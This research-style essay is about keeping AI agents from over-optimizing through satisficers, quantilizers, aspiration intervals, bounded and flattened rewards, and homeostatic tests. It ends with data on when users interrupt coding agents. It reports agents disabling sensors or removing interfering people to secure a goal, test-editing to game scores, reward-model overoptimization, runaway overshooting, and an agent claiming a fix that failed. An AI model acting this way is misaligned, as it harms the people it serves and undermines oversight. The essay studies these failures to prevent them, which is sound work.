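Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has made the right number of paperclips, and each recount finds and fixes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The first recount raises the probability of success to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The second adds 0.09 points and the third 0.009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so an agent that cares about nothing else always prefers another check. When recounting stops helping, it can buy better cameras, install backup power, or guard against people who might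 take a paperclip or switch it off. Accepting 95 to 105 paperclips would make success more likely from the start, but the agent would still have an incentive to keep raising the odds.

A penalty for effort gives the agent a reason to stop. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0005 in the same units, the agent recounts twice and then stops. The energy bill likewise gives a heating controller a reason to stop. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent could use. If it covers only the agent's own computing time, the agent can use other people's computers to keep checking.

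The designer could also tell the agent to stop at 99% confidence, but that makes it a threshold satisficer again, with the problem Armstrong identified. A reply under Armstrong's post points out that if a further rule said the agent's confidence must never fall back below 99%, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its confidence. A heating controller under a similar rule could disconnect its thermometer at 22 °C.

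Another reader suggested that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, since people would resist and might defeat it, whereas they would probably grant a modest request. The same reasoning applies to an agent that maximizes its chance of being in range, as long as people can stop it. If it became capable enough to overcome resistance reliably, removing the people who might interfere could raise its chance of success by a last fraction of a percent.

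### Sampling from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to use a score without maximizing it. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, the designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random.

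Suppose a human worker is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the ten with the highest scores. Each of these had a probability of 1/1,000 and now has a probability of 1/10, which is 100 times as high. The other 990 drop to zero. In general, if γ(a) is the trusted probability of action a and p(a) is the quantilizer's, then:

p(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound on harm:

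expected harm = Σ p(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)·h(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. For q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that amount. If the human would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan ranks in the top 1%.

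The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Someone who instead searches for the most extreme apple by a faulty measure might find the rotten one every time.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee on harm achieves a higher expected score. If no plan's probability may rise more than 100-fold, an agent gets the highest expected score by raising the top-ranked plan's probability 100-fold, then the next plan's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

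MIRI replies to Armstrong that building a maximizer may be a good way to pass a threshold but not to imitate a random draw from trusted plans. If a human would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. This limit is useful only if the humans being imitated rarely build maximizers. AI developers train systems to maximize scores all the time, so a quantilizer that learned from them could easily do the same. *Embedded Agency* also expresses doubt that quantilizers would build other quantilizers as their successors.

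### When the trusted distribution is poor

If harmful plans are common in the trusted distribution, or tend to score well, the bound may be too weak to be useful. Suppose the trusted distribution consists of programs that human programmers have submitted, and 0.5% of them pass the tests only because the programmer edited the tests. If all of these get higher scores than the honest programs, the quantilizer picks them this often:

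| q | Share of the quantilizer's choices that cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 100% |

A developer who watched only the test scores would see them improve with each row of the table. *Embedded Agency* warns of this pattern, in which stricter selection seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

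A trusted distribution can also be too narrow. A quantilizer never chooses a plan that has zero probability under that distribution, however good the plan is. If the distribution is based on human researchers' plans, the quantilizer can't discover a cure that none of them would try.

Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution for a broad task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on the actions people take and sampling from it. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the model is about rare events. If people would choose a harmful plan one time in a million but the model produces it one time in 10,000, the guarantee is 100 times weaker for that plan.

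A guarantee that holds for one decision gives less protection over many. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each decision carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, 10,000 decisions carry a 63% chance of at least one. Choosing a plan one step at a time is worse. If a harmful plan has three steps, and the quantilizer selects from the top 1% at each step, the plan can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as in the trusted distribution. Selecting among complete plans limits the factor to 100, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly as steps are added.

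*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a less obvious assumption behind the guarantee on overall performance, which is that effects missing from the score can make an action much worse than it looks, but not much better. If some ordinary human actions have very large unnoticed benefits, a quantilizer may rarely choose them, and plain imitation has a better guarantee. In *when to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considers it right to assume that such benefits exist for fully autonomous agents, whose actions can have huge unseen effects in either direction. Carey considered it an open question whether narrower tasks meet Taylor's condition.

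Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores differed from the real aim. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In the first task, a car had to get out of a valley but scored points for being far to the right, and a maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the second, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as unwanted.

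Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the real aim in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task for which theory offered a guarantee. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a faulty score, but they give little reason to prefer it to copying people.

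### Aspiration intervals

A quantilizer still ranks higher-scoring plans as better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) remove this preference in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. In their design, from the volunteer project SatisfIA, the user chooses a measure and a range, called the aspiration, for its expected total over the task. The agent has a model that gives the probability of each result of each action. The task must end after a limited number of steps without returning to an earlier state.

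Suppose an agent must buy printer paper for an office, and the aspiration is 4 to 6 boxes. It can send a van, which has a 50% chance of reaching a depot that sells up to 12 boxes. Otherwise, a closed road diverts the van to a shop that sells up to 4.

The agent first works backwards to find what is possible. At the depot it can buy anything from 0 to 12 boxes, and at the shop anything from 0 to 4. Sending the van therefore gives an expected total between 0 and (12 + 4)/2 = 8. Dima and colleagues call these ranges feasibility sets; with a single measure they are intervals. For any action, the upper end is:

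highest total = Σ (probability of next state) × (gain on the way + highest total from there)

The lower end of the feasible interval uses the lowest totals instead. If the aspiration and the feasible interval don't overlap, the task is impossible, and the agent can detect this before it starts. This check doesn't test whether the means are acceptable, because the feasible interval covers everything the agent could do, good or bad.

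The agent then picks an action and applies the aspiration to it. The range of 4 to 6 fits inside the van's feasible interval of 0 to 8, so the agent uses it unchanged for the van. If the range didn't fit, the agent would shift it until it did, shrink it if necessary, and randomize between this action and another that errs in the opposite direction.

Once the agent knows where the van has arrived, it passes the aspiration on again. The midpoint, 5, is five-eighths of the way from 0 to 8, so the new midpoint is five-eighths of the way along the new feasible interval, which is 7.5 boxes at the depot and 2.5 at the shop. The width stays the same if it fits, so the range is 6.5 to 8.5 at the depot and 1.5 to 3.5 at the shop. These average to the original 4 to 6. Since every step preserves the average, the expected total is sure to be in the range if the agent's model is correct.

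### An average that no run reaches

The guarantee covers the average over many runs, but not each run. For example, an agent with an aspiration of 5 and only two actions, worth 2 and 8, can choose between them by tossing a fair coin. It gets 5 on average but misses by 3 every time. A room that alternates between 10 and 34 °C also averages 22 °C, but it is uncomfortable at both temperatures. Widening the aspiration to between 4 and 6 doesn't help. The agent can fulfil it by choosing the action worth 8 with any probability from one-third to two-thirds, but each result is still either 2 or 8.

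With only these two actions, no design could do better. In the paper-buying example, though, the agent misses a range it could have hit. It buys about 7 or 8 boxes at the depot, and 2 or 3 at the shop. A human buyer would take 6 at the depot and 4 at the shop, which is within the range every time and has the same average of 5. Dima and colleagues' general scheme would allow this, but their specific rule for passing on aspirations doesn't include a search for it.

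They suggest that the agent could prefer actions that reduce variation in the total. It would be more direct to change the measure, counting 1 for a run that ends in the range and 0 for any other, and then set an aspiration of 0.95 to 1 for the expected value. Dima and colleagues describe aspirations of this kind for the probabilities of desired and undesired events. In the two-action case, the only feasible expected value is then 0, so the agent finds out in advance that it can't do what the user asked. In the paper-buying case, the agent would have to choose a solution close to the human buyer's.

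With this measure, the agent has no reason to go from 99% to 99.9% certainty, because both are within the aspiration. The upper end should stay at 1, because if it were 0.99, an agent that could always succeed would have to fail on purpose once in a hundred runs.

If the aspiration range extends to the maximum, the agent starts as a threshold satisficer, so Armstrong's objection applies again. Dima and colleagues reply that the range can shrink as the agent passes it from one step to the next, and may later end below the maximum, which rules out maximizing in more situations. This answers the objection only in part, because an agent could still hand the task to a maximizer if the expected total stayed within the aspiration, unless some other rule prevented it.

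### Several measures at once

With several measures, the aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations, like a comfort zone defined by temperature, humidity and air speed. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never adds the measures up into one score. The shape of the set determines which trade-offs are allowed, so an apple can replace an orange, but no amount of fruit makes up for paying more than €1 apiece.

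Feasible sets for several measures can have complicated shapes, so the agent uses a simpler shape that fits inside. Each corner of this shape is the expected totals of one reference policy. For two measures the shape is a triangle, which takes three policies, and for d measures the agent needs d + 1. Planning time then grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions and only moderately with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

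Many policies usually fulfil the same aspiration, so the agent can try to choose a safer one. It could avoid states with a high "disordering potential", from which it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned, or stay close to a default policy learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any such measure, because the measure might be wrong too. They prefer that the agent choose at random, with safer-looking actions more likely. They have not shown that these criteria prevent serious harm, and the guarantee covers only the measures the user thought to include.

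### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions an agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In their model, the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot with a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world to achieve that objective.

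They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of the harmless robot and that of the capable robot with an objective unrelated to human wishes. They expect the capable robot's performance to be close to zero.

The theorem has four main conditions. The developer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. Whether the agent can reach an outcome is unrelated to how much people value it. The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

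If the agent avoids catastrophe under these conditions, its objective must contain at least this many bits of information about human preferences:

(1/p) × [v·log₂(v/u) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the catastrophe threshold, and u is the average performance under the best unrelated objective plus half a standard deviation. A capable agent trying to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because any particular safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

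The size of the bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand, but it is less data than developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues suppose that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. With v = 0.5, the bracket would reach even one terabyte only if u were smaller than 2 to the power of minus ten trillion.

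The fourth condition is the least realistic. If people dislike one blackout, they probably dislike similar blackouts, and a learned objective can reflect this. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the required information stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are equally easy to reach. But the value of one group still provides no information about the value of another, and the paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. The theorem describes precisely how a capable agent could turn a flawed objective into a catastrophe, but not how likely that is for real objectives.

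### Whether a bounded objective escapes

The theorem still applies when the maximum score is limited, because it covers any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and it allows ties. Under "make 100 paperclips", every world with exactly 100 paperclips gets the same score, whatever else has happened in it. When several policies tie for the highest expected score, the agent in the model chooses among them by a fixed order unrelated to human values. If most of the tied policies have terrible results, the agent will probably choose one of those.

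A bounded score does help when the designer also limits how far the agent may depart from safe behaviour. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that starts from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. It pays a penalty for moving away from this mixture, and a number λ sets how strongly it pursues the score. The agent's probability for a policy π is then:

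P(π) = P₀(π) × e^(λR(π)) / Z

R(π) is the policy's expected score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, e^(λR) is at most e^λ and Z is at least 1, so no policy can become more than e^λ times as likely as it was in the starting mixture. With λ = 4.6, the factor is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and the same bound on expected harm follows. This guarantee requires both the penalty and the cap on scores. Without the cap, a single policy with an enormous score could receive almost all the probability.

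Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimization can also be useful, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the developer provides, some objective and some value of λ make the agent better than the harmless starting point, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find that objective and λ, or whether any value of λ will work for an objective the developer has already chosen.

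A developer can also avoid the first condition by revising the objective while the agent is working. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and that the developer could correct it after watching what it does. Building operators do something similar when they adjust a temperature limit after repeated complaints. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues doesn't cover such revisions, and they leave open when these would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

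They also leave open whether the result applies to today's AI models after training. Developers usually stop training early and release a model that no longer changes, and such a model may not be maximizing any objective. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* cites an argument by Turner that rewards change a network during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. If Turner is right, a developer can't infer whether a trained model will stop at "enough" from whether its reward was bounded.

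## Training and testing language models on bounded objectives

Researchers can test directly whether a model stops at "enough" when more would be harmful. Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, bases such tests on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and other needs within healthy ranges. Drinking too much water is dangerous, as is drinking too little. Pihlakas proposes giving AI agents homeostatic objectives, each with a range in which more is no better and a loss for being below or above that range. An agent should have several of these objectives at once, and a surplus in one shouldn't make up for a shortfall in another.

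### Combining several needs

Suppose an agent keeps an office kitchen stocked with milk and fruit. The office wants 8 to 12 units of each, because it runs out with fewer and throws food away with more. This table compares four ways to combine the two amounts into a score. The range loss is each amount's squared distance from the range, summed over both items. Lower is better for the range loss, and higher is better for the other three.

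| Milk, fruit | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Minimum | Range loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 20 | 4.61 | 10 | 0 |
| 20, 10 | 30 | 5.30 | 10 | 64 |
| 20, 4 | 24 | 4.38 | 4 | 80 |
| 40, 4 | 44 | 5.08 | 4 | 800 |

The plain sum ranks 40 units of milk and 4 of fruit highest. The logarithm is concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. This ranks 10 units of each above 20 of milk and 4 of fruit, but 40 units of milk still outweigh the missing fruit. With the minimum, no amount of milk can make up for the missing fruit, but 20 units of milk score the same as 10. Only the range loss penalizes both the shortage of fruit and the wasted milk.

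*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) proposed curves that punish losses much more than they reward gains. One of them scores a gain of x as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x as 1 − e^x. Offsetting a loss of 3, which scores −19.1, would take a gain of about 194 million on another objective. In four small simulated worlds, agents using this curve learned faster than agents that first had to reach a threshold on a safety measure.

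Smith and colleagues prefer smooth curves partly because a designer may not know the right threshold in advance. But the designer still has to choose the curves' zero point and the size of one unit. If the unit is ten times as large, the same loss of 3 becomes 0.3 and scores only −0.35.

Changing the weights in a plain sum doesn't always lead to a balanced choice. If the only options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided options always wins because the better of the two gets at least 5 while the balanced option gets 4. *Harmony Harness* (2026) raises this problem for the software that surrounds an AI agent and supplies its instructions and tools. The paper's automatic search for better versions of this software works on whichever goal, functionality or safety, has the larger weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

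### Two language models in a simulated body

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep variables in balance over many steps. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps. In the main task, a model managed two independent variables, each with a target of 100. At every step, random changes moved both variables by a few units, and the model chose how much to consume to raise each one. If a variable was too high, the model could only wait for it to fall. The model received its rewards as text, with no penalty within a band around the target.

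Both models rarely failed with a single variable. With two variables, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini worked correctly until about step 42, then kept consuming for the second variable, which ended 227 above its target. In another, it requested 15 units at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was requesting 325 units, and the variable ended 10,978 above its target of 100. The model kept the other variable within a few units of its target throughout.

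A different task had no upper limit, but each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before. The model could collect ten units per step, divided between two resources, so keeping them balanced earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten into the first resource and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If the reward were logarithmic, another unit of the neglected resource would have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the prompt improved performance, but in one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini still stopped collecting one resource by step 6.

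In a third task, the models harvested potatoes that grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, even after the stock reached its maximum of 20. Since the stock returned to 20 after a harvest of 4, the model could have taken 4 every time.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures and the raw logs, but no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually didn't recover once they went wrong, although some trials succeeded to the end. They argue that averages would hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different variables. That is a good reason not to average the variables, but they could still have reported how many trials failed. Without that number, readers can't tell whether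 the most dramatic trials were typical.

### Maximizing or repeating

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer, but they make no claim about the mechanism. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on maximizing a single measure. Another is that models continue the pattern of their own recent actions, which appear in the message history.

The worst trial fits the second explanation better. Consumption was unlimited, so a model trying to make the variable as large as possible could have requested a million units at once. Instead, GPT-4o mini added five units to its previous request, as if continuing a number sequence. This did not maximize reward either, because the reward fell as the variable moved away from its target.

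Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the history wasn't strictly necessary for the tasks, so an experiment could separate the explanations by showing a model only the current state. If the model still consumes too much, it can't be copying its past actions. The prompt also needs a control, because the models were told to "optimise for the best rewards", and asking them to keep both variables within the band might produce fewer failures.

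Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the targets and the band themselves. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can follow a range, but it leaves out how a comfort committee finds out which conditions people accept. For an agent in use, the failure would be serious whatever its cause. A controller that heats an office to 50 °C is equally dangerous whether it was optimizing for that temperature or repeating its last adjustment.

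### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on 2026 models, so the results may not apply to them. Several newer experiments cover parts of the same problem.

*SynthDCB* (2026) tested five leading models on 180 device-control tasks. Agents often kept going after they had done enough. After ten turns, the share of goals that their actions had already secured was 19 to 45 percentage points higher than the share of goals in runs they had ended. Some of the extra turns may have been sensible checks, since an agent's actions aren't always certain to work. Continuing mainly wasted time here, unlike in the runaway trials in *BioBlue*.

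An agent that keeps working after it has finished a task can also undo the result. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of computer work of different lengths. On one text-editing task, the agent trained on records of up to 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 steps, while the agent trained on records of up to 16K succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 steps. Eight attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. In the logs from another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting issue and then broke the program while trying to fix it. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors, so training only on shorter records would make it worse at those.

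Models can also stay with one goal for too long. In a task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players could leave their current goal for a better one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and just once in each. Other models showed this tendency less. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 39 goals on average, as did the human players, and GPT-5 completed about 37.

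An explicit upper limit can reduce excessive requests, but it can also draw requests toward the limit itself. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents requested shares of a common resource. When the instructions were to maximize total welfare, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score for excessive claims was 0.64 without a cap, 0.02 with a hidden cap and 0.07 with a visible one. Among decisions where the agent needed fewer than 30 units, requests for exactly the cap rose from 2 of 256 to 16 of 256 when the cap was visible. Adding a rule to request only what was needed reduced them to zero. These comparisons were made after the fact, but the pattern resembles what happened in Japanese offices when the 28 °C limit became a target.

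### Stopping a reward before it misleads

Developers can also build limits into training. They commonly ask people to compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores new answers. Further training adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how answers first improve and then get worse as the score rises, with stock phrases such as "Certainly!" as one symptom of the decline.

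In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed finding the reward model score at which quality starts to decline and stopping there. They used constrained training, in which a multiplier adjusts the weight on each score, as in a heating controller with a violation budget. This approach matters most when a developer combines several reward models, because quality can start to decline at a different score for each model and nobody knows the right weights in advance.

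*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reused the method with a single reward model. It first trained chatbots to maximize the reward without restraint and plotted their rewards against scores from a separate "gold" model, which stands in for true quality. Suppose the gold score rises until the reward reaches 6, then falls. The next training run sets the constraint at 6 and keeps the chatbot as close as possible to its starting behaviour while meeting it. Because repeated runs gave different turning points, the researchers used the most cautious one.

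This limit is closer to comfort research than one picked by hand, because it comes from measuring where results get worse. But those measurements come from the gold model rather than a survey of users. Even with a perfect gold model, the limit would mark the best quality reached in those runs, not the lowest quality that people find acceptable. A different training method might also lead to exploitation of the reward model at a score below the limit, such as 5.

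### Rewards that flatten out

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the shape of the reward instead of stopping at a fixed score. They chose a reference answer that counts as good enough and calculated the probability, p, that a person would prefer the new answer to it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r₀ is its score for the reference. The new reward is the logarithm of p. It can't exceed zero, because a probability can't exceed one. When r is well below r₀, the reward rises almost linearly with r, but it quickly flattens once r exceeds r₀.

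Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, and the reward model may not measure it reliably. With the original reward and a moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. With the new reward, it multiplies it by only 1.01. The new reward still gives a factor of five for an improvement from 10% to 50%, so training concentrates on improving poor answers.

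The flat top also limits how much training can raise the probability of any one answer, much as a quantilizer does. Wang and colleagues set the reference for their helpfulness test at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. About 15% of those answers therefore have a p of at least one half, so the average p is at least 0.075. Ideal training with the same moderate penalty multiplies each answer's probability by p and divides by this average, so no answer can become more than about 13 times (1/0.075) as likely as before. If the penalty is ten times weaker, the limit rises to about 6,800, which gives much less protection.

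Adding the new rewards also prevents a strength on one objective from hiding a weakness on another. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good enough on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The original rewards add up to the same total for both answers. With the new rewards, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. This assumes the two judgments are independent given the question and answer, which would not hold for a judge who dislikes evasive answers on both counts.

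Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. At every distance from the starting model, the new reward gave a higher win rate than the original, as judged by two other AI models. The chatbots also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored highly. When they combined both goals, performance under the original rewards fell as the chatbot moved far from its starting point, while the new rewards did much better at those distances.

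The choice of reference mattered as much as the curve. Using zero as the reference for every question led to worse performance than the original reward did. If the reference is too low, training stops improving answers that are still poor, and if it is too high, the curve has almost no effect.

People supplied the comparisons but didn't decide what was good enough. For harmlessness, the researchers used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. The 85th percentile for helpfulness is a position in a ranking, so the standard is low for a weak model, and most answers from even an excellent model fail it. This is like setting a comfort limit at the best 15% of offices without asking whether their occupants are comfortable. A developer could instead ask people whether each answer is acceptable and place the reference where, say, 80% agree.

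### Floors at answer time

A developer can also apply limits without retraining, by generating several answers and choosing among them. Satisficing methods for this step maximize one measure while requiring others to reach a floor. Suppose a model produces four answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| D | 3 | 10 | 13 |

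The sum selects C. With a harmlessness floor of 5, the rule rejects A and selects B, the most helpful of the rest. With a floor of 7, it selects C. The developer can set a higher floor for medical questions than for recipes without changing the model, but generating extra answers takes more computing power.

B is only just above the floor, which will be common whenever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. As with a heating controller, the developer needs a margin for measurement errors. The floor also doesn't stop the search from selecting harmful answers that the test wrongly passes. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, the harmlessness test wrongly passes 2% of those, and any that pass look more helpful than all the harmless answers. With ten answers to choose from, the rule selects a harmful one about 2% of the time. With 191, the largest number Wang and colleagues used when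 they tested their combined reward this way, the figure is 32%.

The rule Simon's house seller follows would select the first answer that reached every floor. If all the harmless answers pass, this rule selects a harmful one only 0.2% of the time, however many answers the model could generate. It gives up any gain in helpfulness above the floor, so the developer has to set that floor at a level users find good enough.

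### From bounded rewards to bounded aims

Wang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on the flattened reward produced fewer answers with extremely high scores and fewer with very low ones. The bound therefore changed how the models answered the kind of question they were trained on. This finding is weaker evidence about the models' aims, because a single answer gives a model little opportunity to keep pursuing something after it has enough.

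The agents trained on records of computer work give a reason for doubt. Each task was scored only as solved or unsolved, so the agents gained nothing by continuing after they had solved it, yet longer training records made them more likely to continue. They seem to have learned both the goal of finishing and a habit of persisting from the examples.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train models on weighted sums of rewards, and that this teaches models to neglect one objective in favor of another. They expect concave rewards to teach balance instead, but their experiments didn't include any training. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), small agents had already learned from homeostatic rewards to move around a grid and restore several internal levels that kept running down. Those agents were trained and tested on the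 same kind of task, so their success doesn't show that a language model would carry moderation over to new tasks.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the original reward and one with the flattened reward. Both would then run the two-variable task for several hundred steps, with and without their message history. If the copy trained on the flattened reward stayed in range more often, it would have learned something about stopping that applied beyond its training questions.

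## What people's interruptions of AI agents show

People who use an AI agent at work can stop it themselves, and records of when they do are the closest thing developers have to a thermostat log. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses such records from Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

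### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

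Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise, so interruptions don't necessarily mean that people distrust the agent. Someone who approves actions one at a time can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who has turned on automatic approval has to watch the agent and interrupt it instead.

Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If 20% of turns have automatic approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 9%. The switch to automatic approval could therefore produce the whole increase, but only if people interrupt 21 times as often in that mode, so other causes probably contribute. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks or recognize trouble sooner. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their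 750th session.

Better agents can reduce how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides later figures from coding sessions that developers agreed to make public. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from more than 700 software projects. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. This figure isn't evidence for or against the rise to 9% in Anthropic's sample, because it covers different people and doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

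The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting questions.

### Why people step in

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their likely cause. These were the common reasons:

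| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 14% of the interruptions were therefore not complaints. The people who had enough help had reached what Simon called their aspiration level before the agent finished. A developer who counted every interruption as a failure would train the agent on misleading data.

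Counting interruptions also misses most of the disagreement. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns after the agent had finished, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Baumann and colleagues distinguish corrections, rejections of the work and reports that something is broken. In one case, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing. Language models classified the turns, so the exact shares are uncertain. The users were early adopters, and about 16% of sessions came from the logging tool maker's own project. The sample also omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, which may include some of the worst failures.

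The timing of an interruption can help explain it. Some coding agents write a plan and then ask to carry it out. The step that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of agthe agents' actions in *SWE-chat*, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. These users had seen the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code. In one session, a user asked the agent to change a documentation file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which suggests that the request was clear and the agent had misread it.

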